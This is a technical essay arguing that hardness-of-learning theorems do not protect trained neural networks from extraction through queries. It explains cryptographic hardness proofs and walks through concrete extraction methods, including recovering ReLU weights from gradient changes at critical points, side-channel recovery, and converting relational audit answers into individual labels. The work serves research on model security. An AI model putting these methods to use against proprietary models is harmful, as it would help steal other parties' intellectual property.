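# Why worst-case hardness of learning does not protect trained models from extraction

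## From a hard class of networks to the safety of one model

Model extraction means building a copy of a machine-learning model from its answers to queries. The practice exists because companies sell the use of a model but keep its weights (the numbers set in training that determine everything a neural network computes) on their own servers. A customer sends inputs through an interface and gets outputs back, and can save those outputs and try to build a second network from them. The network the customer tries to copy is called the target model.

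*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) divides attackers by their goals. A thief wants a working product without paying for data and training, and so cares about accuracy, which is how often the copy is right. An attacker doing reconnaissance wants a private copy for rehearsing attacks against the original, and so cares about fidelity, which is how often the copy agrees with the target, errors included. Perfect agreement on every possible input is called functional equivalence, and it is the most an attacker can get from answers alone. For the usual kind of neuron, doubling the incoming weights and the constant while halving the outgoing weights leaves every answer unchanged, so an attacker who sees only answers cannot tell which version the company holds.

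Computational learning theory is the study of which functions an efficient algorithm can learn, where "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. Many of its results about neural networks are negative. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) proves that, if either of two standard cryptographic assumptions holds, no efficient algorithm can learn every network of a certain fixed depth, even when it can request the network's output on any input. A customer who queries a company's model through an interface has much the same access. However, the result does not imply that a particular model is safe from copying, because an algorithm that cannot learn every network may still learn that one.

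Ajarra and Basu (2026) reason this way in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, where they propose a way for outside auditors to measure a model's bias without learning the model. The auditors see only the answers to "bias probes", which compare the model's behaviour across groups of people. Ajarra and Basu show that selecting a bounded set of these comparisons that is sufficient to identify the candidate models is NP-complete, and they present this as protection against extraction. But NP-completeness means only that, unless P = NP, every efficient algorithm fails on some instances of the problem. It doesn't show that a particular company's model gives rise to one of those instances. In their experiments, several different models remained compatible with the answers the auditor received. This is better evidence, but it concerns a much narrower interface than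 the one most customers use.

### Networks, learners and access

The networks in these theorems are mostly ReLU networks. A neuron in such a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, call the result z, and outputs max(0, z). A row of these neurons is a hidden layer, and a network with one hidden layer computes

F(x) = W₁ ReLU(W₀x + b₀) + b₁

where the W's are tables of weights and the b's are constants. Deeper networks repeat the inner step. Since every neuron is either off or passing its sum along unchanged, the whole function consists of flat linear pieces that meet at creases. An input at which some neuron switches between off and on is a critical point, and it lies on a crease. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, built an attack on this fact: the slope changes only at critical points, and from the change an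 attacker can work out the weights of the neuron that switched.

The standard definition of learning goes back to Leslie Valiant in 1984. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, gives it in full. An unknown function f comes from a class C, and the learner knows C. The learner receives pairs (x, f(x)), with each input x drawn independently from some distribution D, and must output a predictor h. The error parameter ε limits how often h may be wrong:

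Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε, for x drawn from D.

The learner may miss the error target with probability at most δ, the confidence parameter, because the sample may be unrepresentative. This standard is therefore called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. An algorithm learns the class if it meets the standard for every f in C and every D. Theorists also study versions with a fixed D. Chen and colleagues use Gaussian inputs, and they measure error by the average squared difference because their networks output real numbers.

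In Valiant's basic definition the learner has sample access, so it sees labelled inputs from a distribution it does not control. With query access it chooses any input and sees the output. (Learning theorists call these membership queries or label queries.) Queries can make learning enormously faster. According to Servedio, if a function of n bits depends on only k of them, there is no known way to learn it from examples under an arbitrary distribution that is faster than brute force, which takes about n^k steps. With queries, the learner can find the relevant bits by binary search and learn the function in a number of steps polynomial in n and 2^k. For n = 1,000 and k = 10, n^k is 10^30 and 2^k is about a thousand. A model's owner can therefore conclude very little from a theorem about sample access when a customer can choose inputs, which is why the query result of Chen and colleagues deserves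 the most attention.

Learners also differ in what they may output. Proper learning requires h to belong to C, while improper learning accepts any predictor that runs in reasonable time. A thief doesn't need the copy to have the original's architecture, so only hardness of improper learning could protect an owner. Proving that kind of hardness takes stronger assumptions. In Servedio's account, results against proper learning generally rest on NP-hardness, while results against improper learning rest on cryptographic or other average-case hardness assumptions.

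### Two claims with their quantifiers

A worst-case hardness theorem has this form:

> For every efficient learner A, there is a network f in the class C such that A fails on f.

The owner of a target model f* needs this:

> For the one network f*, every efficient attacker A fails on f*.

In the theorem, the hard network is chosen after the learner and may depend on it. Different learners may fail on different networks, and f* need not be any of them.

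Suppose that C contains two kinds of network. Some are ordinary, say every image classifier and credit scorer that any company has trained or ever will. The others compute a keyed cipher with a one-bit output, with one network for each of the 2^128 possible keys. Without the key, nobody can feasibly predict the cipher's next output much better than by tossing a coin. Now suppose an algorithm can copy every ordinary network perfectly but none of the ciphers. This would be consistent with the theorem, because the algorithm fails on some network in C, yet every model that anyone has trained could be copied.

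The ciphers may vastly outnumber the ordinary networks, in which case a network picked uniformly from C would almost certainly defeat the algorithm. This does not protect the owner's model, because companies do not get their models by picking uniformly from C.

The hardness in such theorems is a property of the class, whose individual members can be very simple. *On classical advice, sampling advice and complexity assumptions for learning separations* (2024) gives the example of the 2^n functions on n bits that each output 1 at a single input and 0 everywhere else. Each is trivial to compute, but no learner with a polynomial number of random examples can reliably identify which function labeled them, because every label is 0 until the special input appears.

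None of this means that trained networks must be easy to learn because they are "nice". In *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks*, Shamir (2016) noted that simple gradient methods routinely train networks in practice, although most theoretical results were negative in a worst-case sense. He asked whether niceness of the inputs or of the target function is enough to guarantee that such methods succeed, and gave evidence that neither is enough alone. Well-behaved target functions can still be hard to learn on difficult input distributions, and some simple target functions are hard for gradient methods even on well-behaved inputs.

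### Why one fixed network cannot be hard to learn

This problem cannot be fixed by proving hardness for f* itself, because for any fixed network there is a program with the network's weights already written into its code. For f*, that program prints an exact copy without making any queries, in about the time it takes to write the weights down. It counts as an attacker even if nobody outside the company could identify it, because "every efficient attacker" covers all programs.

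Similarly, for any given password there is a short program that prints it, but this doesn't make every password weak. A password is strong if it was picked in a way that makes it hard to guess, even for someone who knows the method. This is why cryptographers define the security of a cipher over a random key. The query theorem of Chen and colleagues rests on the same kind of statement, that no efficient learner can predict the keyed function noticeably more than half the time, *on average over the key* as well as over the test input.

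A security claim about a trained model needs a distribution from which the target network is drawn. Worst-case hardness does not specify one. It means that every efficient learner fails on at least one network in the class, though it may still succeed on all the others. Average-case hardness means that every efficient learner fails with substantial probability on a network drawn from a stated distribution. Smoothed analysis is between the two. An adversary picks the weights, a little random noise is added to them, and the learner must succeed on the resulting network with high probability. A class is hard in the smoothed sense if, for every efficient learner, the adversary can choose weights for which the learner does not reach that probability of success. This hardness cannot depend on the exact values of the weights, because the noise changes them.

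As *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) points out, the PAC model is worst-case over the function to be learned and average-case over the inputs on which the predictor must do well. Cryptographic assumptions give more than this definition requires, because they also supply a distribution over functions on which learning is hard on average. The theorem of Chen and colleagues is therefore more than a worst-case result. Their proof includes a hard distribution, sampled by drawing a random key and writing out the network that computes the cipher for that key. If the assumptions hold, an owner who got a model that way would have real protection. But owners get their models by running an optimiser on data from some starting weights, and the proof does not cover the distribution of models that this process produces.

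### The inference as five premises

To get from a hardness theorem to the safety of a deployed model, an owner has to assume all of the following.

1. The weights of the target resemble the weights in the proof.
2. The attacker has only the access that the proof allows.
3. The attacker needs the kind of success that the proof rules out.
4. The attacker starts with no knowledge of the weights.
5. The asymptotic bound already bites at the size of the real network.

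There is reason to doubt that a trained network resembles the hard networks in the class. Carlini and colleagues compare extraction to a chosen-plaintext attack, in which a codebreaker feeds chosen inputs to a cipher and tries to recover the key. Cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that withstand this attack. Engineers train networks to be accurate, not to resist extraction, and Carlini and colleagues would find it "deeply surprising" if networks resisted it anyway. This is a good plausibility argument, but it doesn't establish how much work extraction takes.

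An attacker may have less access than the theorem assumes, for example when a company returns only the winning class and no scores. An attacker may also have more access. Jagielski and colleagues cite work by Batina and others, who recovered a functionally equivalent network by measuring the power consumption of the microprocessor that ran it. A theorem about inputs and outputs does not cover this kind of attack.

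A hardness result also depends on what counts as success. One-point functions are hard to identify, but a copy that always outputs 0 is wrong on just one input in 2^n. Jagielski and colleagues prove something similar for networks. They construct a class of shallow networks, 3k neurons wide, that an attacker cannot copy exactly without on the order of p^k queries, where p is the number of values each input feature can take (256 for an 8-bit pixel). Such a network can be non-zero on as little as a p^−k fraction of its inputs, and the attacker has to find that fraction. A thief would have no reason to look for it, since the constant zero agrees with the network almost everywhere. Chen and colleagues rule out even a rough copy, with an average squared error of 1/16 on networks with outputs between 0 and 1. But they average over Gaussian inputs, and a thief wants a copy that works on photographs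 or loan applications. Jagielski and colleagues note that natural data tend to occupy a thin part of the input space, where high fidelity is significantly easier than functional equivalence.

The PAC model leaves out almost all of an attacker's prior knowledge, because its learner knows only the class the function belongs to. Real attackers know what the model is for, and they can often get public datasets or published models for related tasks. Jagielski and colleagues let their attacker use part of a public collection of 1.3 million images, without labels, against a classifier trained on a billion proprietary images. If the owner fine-tuned the target from a published model, the attacker may have weights close to the target's before sending any queries. All this knowledge narrows the distribution of networks the target could have come from, and the target's protection depends on how hard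 the remaining networks are to learn.

### Asymptotic bounds and concrete cost

The last premise is the easiest to overlook. Ruling out efficient learners means that the number of steps needed to learn grows faster than every polynomial in the problem size n. This does not give the number of steps at any particular n. A learner that takes n^(log₂ n) steps is inefficient by this standard, yet at n = 16 it needs only 65,536 steps, a trivial number for a computer. Even an efficient learner can be impractical, since one that takes n^10 steps needs 10^30 of them at n = 1,000, which is too many to run.

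The class of ciphers with 128-bit keys is not hard to learn asymptotically, because trying all 2^128 keys takes a fixed number of steps, which counts as polynomial time. (The theorems avoid this by letting the key grow with n.) In practice, learning the class is infeasible, purely because of the computation required. A bound in Servedio's survey shows that a learner with unlimited time can learn any finite class C from (1/ε)(ln|C| + ln(1/δ)) random examples. For 2^128 functions, with ε and δ both at 1 percent, that is about 9,300 examples. An attacker could collect that many through an interface in an afternoon and still have no feasible way to find the key that fits them.

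Carlini and colleagues measure attacks concretely, as codebreakers do, by the number of queries on chosen inputs and the amount of computation. One of their attacks took 2^21.5 queries, about three million, and under an hour to extract a network of about 100,000 parameters that recognised handwritten digits. An owner would want to know the minimum number of queries and amount of computation that any attack on this sort of model would need. The asymptotic theorems do not provide these figures. The p^k bound of Jagielski and colleagues comes closer, giving on the order of four billion queries for 8-bit pixels and k = 4, but it holds for networks built to give the same output on almost every input.

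If any of the five premises is false, the owner loses the guarantee, but extraction may still be hard. Carlini and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the architecture, can submit arbitrary inputs and receives raw outputs computed in 64-bit arithmetic, and a commercial interface may allow none of this. Attackers have no universal guarantee either. Jagielski and colleagues stress that any efficient method for functionally equivalent extraction must assume something about its target, because some networks defeat it. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, judge existing theory insufficient to quantify the limits of extractability. A given trained network may well be very hard to copy, even though nobody has proved why, and for now the way to find out is to attack it and measure the effort required.

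## How hardness proofs choose the weights

Chen and colleagues prove their query theorem by starting from a function that nobody can predict, then building a network with weights chosen to compute that function exactly. The networks in the theorem are therefore very unusual.

### A keyed function inside a network

The proofs start with a pseudorandom function, or PRF, which is a family of functions f_s that turn a string of d bits into a single bit, with one function for each secret key s. Anyone with the key can compute f_s quickly, but without it, no efficient algorithm can tell f_s from a table of coin tosses, even if the algorithm picks the inputs.

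Valiant pointed out in 1984 that no efficient learner can learn a PRF from queries. Suppose an efficient learner could query a PRF f_s and then predict its value at new random inputs with 60 percent accuracy. If f_s were replaced with a table of coin tosses, the same learner would be right only half the time, because the value at any input it hasn't queried is a fresh toss. Running the learner and checking its score would therefore distinguish f_s from the table, which no efficient test can do if f_s is a PRF.

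Nobody has proved that PRFs exist, so the theorem needs an assumption, and Chen and colleagues offer two options. Under the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption, no efficient algorithm given g, g^a and g^b can tell g^(ab) from a random element, where g is an element of a suitable group and a and b are random and secret. The Learning with Errors assumption involves a secret vector w of whole numbers modulo q. An observer sees random vectors x, each with the value of w·x modulo q plus a small random error, and cannot efficiently tell these values from random numbers. Cryptographers have built PRFs from either assumption.

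What matters for networks is that very shallow circuits can compute these PRFs. The circuits consist of AND, OR, NOT and threshold gates, where a threshold gate outputs 1 if at least k of its inputs are 1. ReLU neurons can imitate such a gate. If s is the number of inputs that equal 1, then

ReLU(s − k + 1) − ReLU(s − k)

is 0 when s is at most k − 1, and 1 when s is at least k. A circuit with L layers of gates therefore becomes a network with L hidden layers, and the key sits in some of its weights and constants. Under Diffie-Hellman the shallowest known PRF circuits have four layers.

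### The lift to real inputs

The network built so far is safe only on strings of bits, but a customer can send any real numbers. The PRF assumption doesn't cover an input like (1, 0, 0.75), and the network's output on it might well reveal the key. Rounding each number to 0 or 1 first would solve this, but a ReLU network can't round exactly because it computes only continuous functions, and rounding has a jump.

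Daniely and Vardi (2021), in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, found a way around the problem, for learners with sample access. Chen and colleagues extended it to queries. The lifted network computes

f_lifted(z) = ReLU( f(softsign(z)) − bad(z) ).

The function softsign turns each real coordinate into a bit, except when the coordinate is within some small δ of zero. It is 0 below −δ and 1 above δ, and it rises linearly in between. The function bad measures how many coordinates are too close to zero. Each coordinate within δ of zero adds 1, each coordinate further than 2δ from zero adds nothing, and the contribution falls linearly between those distances. Since f never outputs more than 1, the difference is zero or negative whenever bad is at least 1, and the outer ReLU then outputs exactly zero.

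Take δ = 0.01 and the input z = (0.8, −1.3, z₃):

| z₃ | softsign(z₃) | bad(z) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0 | f(1, 0, 1) |
| 0.015 | 1 | 0.5 | ReLU(f(1, 0, 1) − 0.5) |
| 0.005 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |

The fractional bit in the last row never affects the output. For every real z, the lifted network outputs ReLU(f(sign(z)) − bad(z)), where sign(z) is a proper string of bits. The attacker can compute bad(z) without querying the network, because it doesn't depend on the key. A query with real numbers therefore reveals no more than one query to the PRF.

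This also defeats the attack of Carlini and colleagues, which recovers a neuron's weights from the change in slope at its critical points. In the lifted network, the neurons that encode the key turn on or off only where some coordinate is within δ of zero, and the output is constant there. The slope changes an attacker can find come from the alarm and the outer ReLU.

Approximating the jump leaves a small region where the output is uninformative. With d = 128 and δ = 0.0001, the softsign has a slope of 5,000, and about 2 percent of Gaussian inputs have a coordinate in the alarm zone. Chen and colleagues keep the growth of the weights polynomial in d, because arbitrarily large weights could approximate the jump arbitrarily closely and make the result trivial.

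### From a copied network to a broken PRF

Suppose an attacker could copy every lifted network. A codebreaker facing an unknown f_s could then run the attacker as a subroutine. Whenever the attacker queries the lifted network at z, the codebreaker queries f_s at sign(z), subtracts bad(z), applies the ReLU and returns the result. These are exactly the lifted network's outputs, so the attacker eventually produces a copy of it.

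To predict f_s at a new string of bits, the codebreaker draws Gaussian magnitudes, sets their signs according to the bits, and runs the copy on the result. An output on the wrong side of 1/2 is off by at least 1/2, so its squared error is at least 1/4. With an average squared error of 1/16, at most a quarter of the outputs can therefore be wrong. After subtracting 2 percentage points for the alarm zone, the codebreaker would still be right about 73 percent of the time, which is impossible for a PRF.

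If the Diffie-Hellman assumption holds, the theorem applies to networks with six hidden layers, four to compute the PRF and two added by the lift. Under the Learning with Errors assumption, the same holds for some constant number of layers, which the theorem does not specify. The error of 1/16 that the theorem rules out is not very demanding, since always answering 1/2 already gives an error of about 1/4.

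Depth matters because in 2021 Chen, Klivans and Meka gave an efficient query algorithm for arbitrary networks with one hidden layer. The 2022 theorem leaves open the depths between one hidden layer and the depth at which it proves hardness. Chen and colleagues suggest that settling these cases is tied to an old question in circuit complexity about how shallow a circuit for a PRF can be.

The proof is average-case over keys but still worst-case over networks, because every hard network in it belongs to a *planted* family, made by hiding a randomly drawn key inside a fixed structure. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2^32,000,000 possible weight settings, and with 128-bit keys the construction uses only 2^128 of them.

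### Why a hidden parity is not enough

Planting a secret in a network's weights doesn't necessarily protect it against queries. For example, a hidden parity function outputs 1 if an odd number of the bits in a secret subset of its d input bits are 1. A network with one hidden layer can compute this function by adding up the bits in the subset and applying a zigzag function to the total.

A hidden parity is very hard for statistical-query learners. Such a learner queries the average of some function of the input and the label over the whole input distribution, rather than seeing individual examples, and gets an answer accurate only to within a tolerance τ. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so these averages give almost no information about which parity is the right one. Telling a hidden parity from random labels takes on the order of 2^d τ² queries. For d = 100 and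 a tolerance of one in a million, this is about 10^18 queries.

But an attacker who can choose inputs needs only 100 queries. In each query, the attacker sets one bit to 1 and the others to 0, and the answer is 1 exactly when that bit is in the secret subset. Even random examples are enough, because each is a linear equation modulo 2 in 100 unknowns, and Gaussian elimination can solve the system with slightly more than 100 examples.

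Chen and colleagues first derived a lower bound for networks with two hidden layers by lifting parities. They called it "somewhat unconvincing" because Gaussian elimination can learn parities efficiently, and gave a second proof from a problem called Learning with Rounding. In this problem, the secret is a vector w of numbers modulo q, and the function returns w·x modulo q, rounded to one of p coarser levels. The rounding stops Gaussian elimination from working, and cryptographers believe that no efficient algorithm can learn the function from random examples.

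However, the two-hidden-layer networks in this proof are hard to learn only when the learner cannot choose the inputs. If every coordinate of x except one is zero, the output depends on a single secret number, and querying a few different values of that coordinate is enough to determine that number.

| Hidden function | Statistical queries | Random examples | Chosen inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | hard (proved) | easy | easy |
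| Learning with Rounding | hard (proved) | hard, by assumption | easy |
| PRF | hard, by assumption | hard, by assumption | hard, by assumption |

A company that sells access to a model needs a hardness result of the kind in the last column, but results on neural networks often belong in the first. For example, Jagielski and colleagues cite a theorem by Das and others that statistical-query learners need a number of samples exponential in the depth to learn deep random networks. They conclude that most learning-based extraction is similarly inefficient, including extraction by stochastic gradient descent. Daniely and Vardi disagree about stochastic gradient descent. They argue that the statistical-query model covers plain gradient descent but not the stochastic version, which examines training points one at a time. In either case, a bound of this kind has little bearing on an attacker who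 designs each query to isolate one unknown.

### What NP-hardness covers

The hardness proofs would be stronger if they assumed only P ≠ NP, which is weaker than the cryptographic assumptions and which almost everybody believes. Daniely and Vardi explain that nobody has managed this because an attacker may output any predictor, which makes it very difficult to show that a successful copy would solve an NP-hard problem. They think this is unlikely to change without a dramatic breakthrough in complexity theory.

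Theorists have proved NP-hardness results about networks, but for tasks other than copying. Jagielski and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to test whether two networks are functionally equivalent, *given the weights of both*. Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. One network always outputs 0. The other takes a string of bits, adds up the numbers that the bits select, and outputs a non-zero value if and only if the total equals the target. For the list 3, 5, 8, 13 and the target 16, its output is non-zero when the bits select 3 and 13 or 3, 5 and 8. The two networks are therefore equivalent exactly when no selection adds up to the target.

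This applies to someone who already has both networks and wants to prove that they never differ. A thief doesn't need that proof, and could make a perfect copy without being able to prove it is perfect.

The bound of order p^k queries in the same paper is a different kind of result because it holds however much computation the attacker has. Jagielski and colleagues pick k input features and divide the range of each into p intervals, which gives p^k boxes. For each box they build a network that is zero everywhere outside it. Three ReLUs per chosen feature form a tent over the box's interval, and one further ReLU fires only when the input is under all k tents. A query that returns zero eliminates only one box. The planted secret here is again a position, that of the box, and if it is picked at random the attacker needs about half of the p^k queries on average to find it, though this protects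 only the part of the network inside the box.

### The knapsack lesson

In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman based an encryption scheme on subset sum, usually called the knapsack cryptosystem. The secret key includes a list in which each number exceeds the sum of all earlier ones, such as 2, 3, 7, 14, 30. Subset sum is trivial for such a list. To decompose 23, take the largest number that fits (14), then the largest that fits the remainder (7), then 2.

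The owner disguises the list by multiplying every number by a secret factor modulo a secret number. With factor 17 and modulus 61, the owner publishes the list 34, 51, 58, 55, 22. To send the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, a sender adds 34, 58 and 55 and transmits 147. An eavesdropper apparently has to solve a subset-sum problem on a list with no visible structure. The owner multiplies 147 by 18 modulo 61, which undoes the factor 17, and gets 23. The owner then uses the easy list to read off the bits.

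In 1982 the cryptographer Adi Shamir broke the basic scheme in polynomial time. Every published list was a disguised easy list, and he found a multiplier and a modulus that turned it back into an easy one. His attack did not solve subset sum in general, which remains NP-complete, but that NP-completeness had no bearing on the lists that Merkle and Hellman's method produced.

Trained models also come out of a particular process, and attackers can use whatever structure the process leaves behind.

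### Relational queries and the cost of choosing them well

Ajarra and Basu made another appeal of this kind in September 2026. In their auditing scheme, an auditor submits one person from each protected group and learns only the differences between the model's decisions. For two groups and a yes-or-no model, the answer is +1, 0 or −1. They state as a theorem that recovering the model from such answers is NP-hard.

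The proof concerns a narrower problem. Given an explicit list of candidate models, an explicit list of permitted queries and a budget B, the problem is to decide whether some set of at most B queries distinguishes every candidate from every other. This is NP-complete because it is a form of the "test cover" problem, in which we are given a table of which diseases trigger which medical tests and must find a small set of tests that distinguishes all the diseases. The proof therefore shows that finding the smallest set of queries is hard in the worst case, but it does not show that identifying the model is hard.

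An attacker who accepts more queries than the minimum can identify the correct candidate with very little computation. The proof excludes cases in which two candidates give the same answers to every permitted query, so every two candidates differ on at least one such query. The attacker picks two candidates, asks a query on which they differ, discards every candidate that contradicts the answer, and repeats until one is left. Each query eliminates at least one candidate, so 999 queries are always enough for a list of 1,000.

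If 999 queries are too many, an attacker who chooses them greedily needs far fewer whenever some small set of queries separates all the candidates. A list of 1,000 candidates contains 499,500 pairs. Suppose B queries would separate them all. Then at every stage, some query separates at least 1/B of the remaining pairs, and the attacker can find it by going through the list. Each step leaves at most a 1 − 1/B share of those pairs, so fewer than one remains after about B × ln(499,500) steps, or 13.1 × B. If an unknown set of 20 queries is the optimum, the greedy attacker needs at most 263. An attacker who accepts an approximate copy can stop sooner, because they don't need to separate candidates that almost always agree.

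A real class of networks is far too large to list or search one candidate at a time. That could be an obstacle for an attacker, but the theorem concerns a different one, since its attack takes the list of candidates as input and runs in time polynomial in the list's length.

No number of relational queries can distinguish a model that approves everyone from one that rejects everyone, because both produce only zeros. But if the auditor can choose pairs freely, one non-zero answer turns the relational interface into an ordinary one that reveals individual labels. An answer of +1, for example, means that the model approved the first person and rejected the second. The auditor can then pair the rejected person with anybody from the first group, and the answer will be the other person's label.

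Ajarra and Basu acknowledge a version of this problem for linear classifiers, where pairing a point with its mirror image reveals the point's label. Their protocol requires the auditor to fix a distribution in advance and select only among pairs drawn from it. In the hardness proof, no person appears in more than one query, which blocks the trick completely. An owner who relies on the scheme has to enforce restrictions like these.

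Their experiments support a more modest claim. They trained linear models, random forests and small neural networks on COMPAS (a dataset on reoffending), German credit records and student records, and compared their auditor, ALeBi, with one that reconstructs the model from ordinary labels. After 1,000 queries, ALeBi generally estimated unfairness with substantially less error than the alternatives, although the reconstructing auditor could reach essentially zero error when it identified the model exactly. ALeBi also leaked substantially less at each query budget.

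This is decent evidence that an auditor who follows the protocol learns less about the model than one who asks for labels, but weaker evidence about how much a determined attacker can learn. Ajarra and Basu plot leakage as the number of individual model responses revealed. If this counts only the labels the owner returns directly, it misses those an attacker can deduce from a +1 or a −1.

### Would training produce such weights?

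The most important feature the hard networks share is a secret that has nothing to do with any data. If an engineer without the key trained a network on the inputs and outputs of a PRF, the training would fail, because training is an efficient algorithm and, by the hardness theorem, no efficient algorithm can learn the PRF from examples. Plain gradient descent would similarly fail to find a large hidden parity. So if a network computes one of these PRFs, somebody almost certainly put the key there on purpose.

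Training cannot produce the box networks unless someone deliberately adds inputs from inside the box to the training data, because without them nothing in the data indicates where the box should be.

The lifted networks also need steep slopes around zero and an output that vanishes whenever any coordinate comes too close to zero. An ordinary training objective doesn't reward this behaviour, and an owner could check the weights for it. In their two-hidden-layer theorem, Chen and colleagues also pad the input, so the network receives d^m coordinates and ignores all but the first d. With d = 64 and m = 3, the model would receive 262,144 numbers and use 64 of them. The padding serves only to keep the network's size polynomial in the number of inputs.

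Two lifted networks with different keys also give exactly the same output on a sizeable share of inputs. The lower bound needs this agreement, because Vempala and Wilmes had shown that polynomially many statistical queries are enough to learn a family in which any two networks almost never agree exactly. Separately trained networks with real-valued scores would rarely agree exactly, so the lower bound probably doesn't apply to them. But that gives an attacker little practical help, since Chen and colleagues describe the algorithm behind Vempala and Wilmes's result as "cheating".

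Ordinary training is therefore unlikely to produce the networks in the proofs. Trained networks could still be hard to copy for other reasons. When Jagielski and colleagues trained 90 copies of one image classifier, nearly all of them matched it on roughly the most typical half of the test images, but agreement was lower on unusual ones. Training also starts from random weights, which the owner can keep secret and no attacker can deduce from knowing the task. A proof about a planted family can't show whether this randomness makes the finished network hard to learn, because that depends on how hard networks with typical weights are to learn.

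## Hardness for random and slightly perturbed weights

*Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights* (Daniely and Vardi, 2020) showed that most networks with one hidden layer and random weights are hard to learn. This result is the best available reply to the complaint that hardness proofs use unnatural weights.

### Random weights and adversarial inputs

Their network has n inputs and m neurons with weight vectors w₁, …, w_m. It has no constants, and it simply adds up the neurons and clips the total:

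h(x) = clip( max(0, w₁·x) + … + max(0, w_m·x), 0, 1 )

The clip replaces any total above 1 with 1. About log² n neurons are enough to make the network hard to learn, which is roughly 100 for n = 1,000. The weights can come from a normal distribution, a uniform distribution on an interval, or a coin toss between +r and −r, among others. For each of these weight distributions, no efficient algorithm can work for every input distribution and get the average squared error on a random network down to 1/10 with probability at least 3/4.

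The theorem also implies that any property that makes these networks easy to learn must be rare among random ones. Suppose 90 percent of these random networks had some property, and an algorithm could learn any network with that property 90 percent of the time. The algorithm would then succeed on a random network with probability at least 0.81, which the theorem rules out. Trained networks could still have a rare property that makes them easy to learn, and Daniely and Vardi suggest looking for useful "unnatural" properties.

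The theorem assumes that random K-SAT is hard. A K-SAT formula is a list of constraints on n true-or-false variables, each of which says that at least one of K named variables has a stated value. For K = 3, an assignment satisfies a random constraint with probability 7/8, so a random formula with more than about 5.2n constraints almost certainly has no satisfying assignment. Telling such a formula from a satisfiable one is difficult. The best algorithms that Daniely and Vardi cite need on the order of n^1.5 constraints to do this, or about 32,000 for n = 1,000. For larger K they need about n^(K/2). The theorem assumes that the required power of n grows without limit as K grows. Nobody has proved this, but many families of algorithms provably fail at the task.

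The proof starts from networks whose weights are all +1 or −1, with every neuron applying the same list of signs to its own block of the input. If random K-SAT is hard, so is learning these networks. Daniely and Vardi then turn the signs into random weights. For example, a block with weights (1, −1, 1) and input (2, 1, 3) gives the neuron a sum of 4. They draw three random factors, say 0.5, 2 and −0.25, multiply each weight by its factor and divide the matching input by the same factor. The weights become (0.5, −2, −0.25), the input becomes (4, 0.5, −12), and the sum is still 4. If the factors come from a distribution symmetric around zero, the new weights have the same distribution as fresh random draws, whatever the signs were. An algorithm that could learn networks with random weights could therefore learn the original ones. For networks in which each neuron has its own weights, a random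 matrix replaces the factors.

This moves the difficulty from the weights to the inputs. Each input has to be scaled up by the same factor that shrank its weight, so whoever picks the input distribution must know the weights. The theorem's definition of learning allows this, because an adversary picks the inputs after seeing the random weights. Real data, such as photographs, are not rescaled to suit a classifier's random initial weights.

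The learner also sees only samples, and in the proof every sample has a label of exactly 0 or 1. The total for each input is therefore either zero or at least 1. The learner never gets an output from the range in between, which would give it much more information about the network.

### The same network under queries

An attacker who chooses the inputs can pick ones on which the clip has no effect. The following attack is not in Daniely and Vardi's paper, and its numbers are invented. The network has two inputs and two neurons, with w₁ = (2, 1) and w₂ = (−1, 3). The total is at most √5 + √10, or about 5.4, times the length of x, so the clip has no effect when x is shorter than about 0.18.

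The attacker moves along the line x = (t, 0.04) from t = −0.1 to t = 0.15. The first neuron's sum is 2t + 0.04, so it switches on at t = −0.02. The second neuron's sum is 0.12 − t, so it switches off at t = 0.12. These are the only critical points on the line.

| Part of the line | Neurons that are on | Gradient of h |
|---|---|---|
| t below −0.02 | second | (−1, 3) |
| t between −0.02 and 0.12 | both | (1, 4) |
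| t above 0.12 | first | (2, 1) |

The attacker doesn't know the middle column but can measure the gradients. Measuring each one takes three queries, one at a point and one after a small step along each axis, and the result is exact because the function is linear between critical points. The gradient changes by (2, 1) at the first critical point and by (1, −3) at the second. Each change is either the weight vector of the neuron that switched or its negative. The attacker can't yet tell which, since a neuron with weights (2, 1) switching on causes the same change as one with weights (−2, −1) switching off.

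The signs follow from the fact that max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z for every number z. Adding this up over the neurons gives

h(x) − h(−x) = (w₁ + … + w_m)·x

as long as x is short enough for the clip to have no effect. At x = (0.1, 0) the two outputs are 0.2 and 0.1, so the first coordinate of w₁ + w₂ is 1. At x = (0, 0.1) they are 0.4 and 0, so the second coordinate is 4. The possible combinations of signs give (3, −2), (1, 4), (−1, −4) and (−3, 2), and only (1, 4) matches. The attacker therefore adds (2, 1) and subtracts (1, −3), which means that the weight vectors are (2, 1) and (−1, 3).

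This works whenever the weight vectors are linearly independent, because then only one combination of signs gives the right sum. Gaussian weight vectors are linearly independent with probability 1 if the network has no more neurons than inputs. With 1,000 inputs and 100 neurons, the line has up to 101 flat parts, and measuring the gradient on each takes 1,001 queries, or about 101,000 in total. Finding the critical points takes far fewer. If the interface returns exact outputs, the copy is perfect on every input. Yet no efficient algorithm can learn this kind of random network from samples if random K-SAT is hard.

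The disguise with random factors would also work if the learner could make queries, but it would not prove that learning is hard, because queries make the original networks easy to learn. An attacker can set one coordinate of a block to 0.1 and all other coordinates to zero. The output is 0.1 if the corresponding weight is +1, and 0 if it is −1.

### Adding noise to planted weights

Daniely, Srebro and Vardi (2023), in *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks*, replaced the adversarial inputs with Gaussian ones, as in the query theorem. They also used smoothed analysis, adding small Gaussian noise to every weight and constant that the adversary picks. The learner's running time may grow polynomially as the noise shrinks. They prove that if local pseudorandom generators exist, no efficient algorithm can learn all such networks with two hidden layers and a ReLU on the output. The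 result also holds for networks with three hidden layers and no ReLU on the output.

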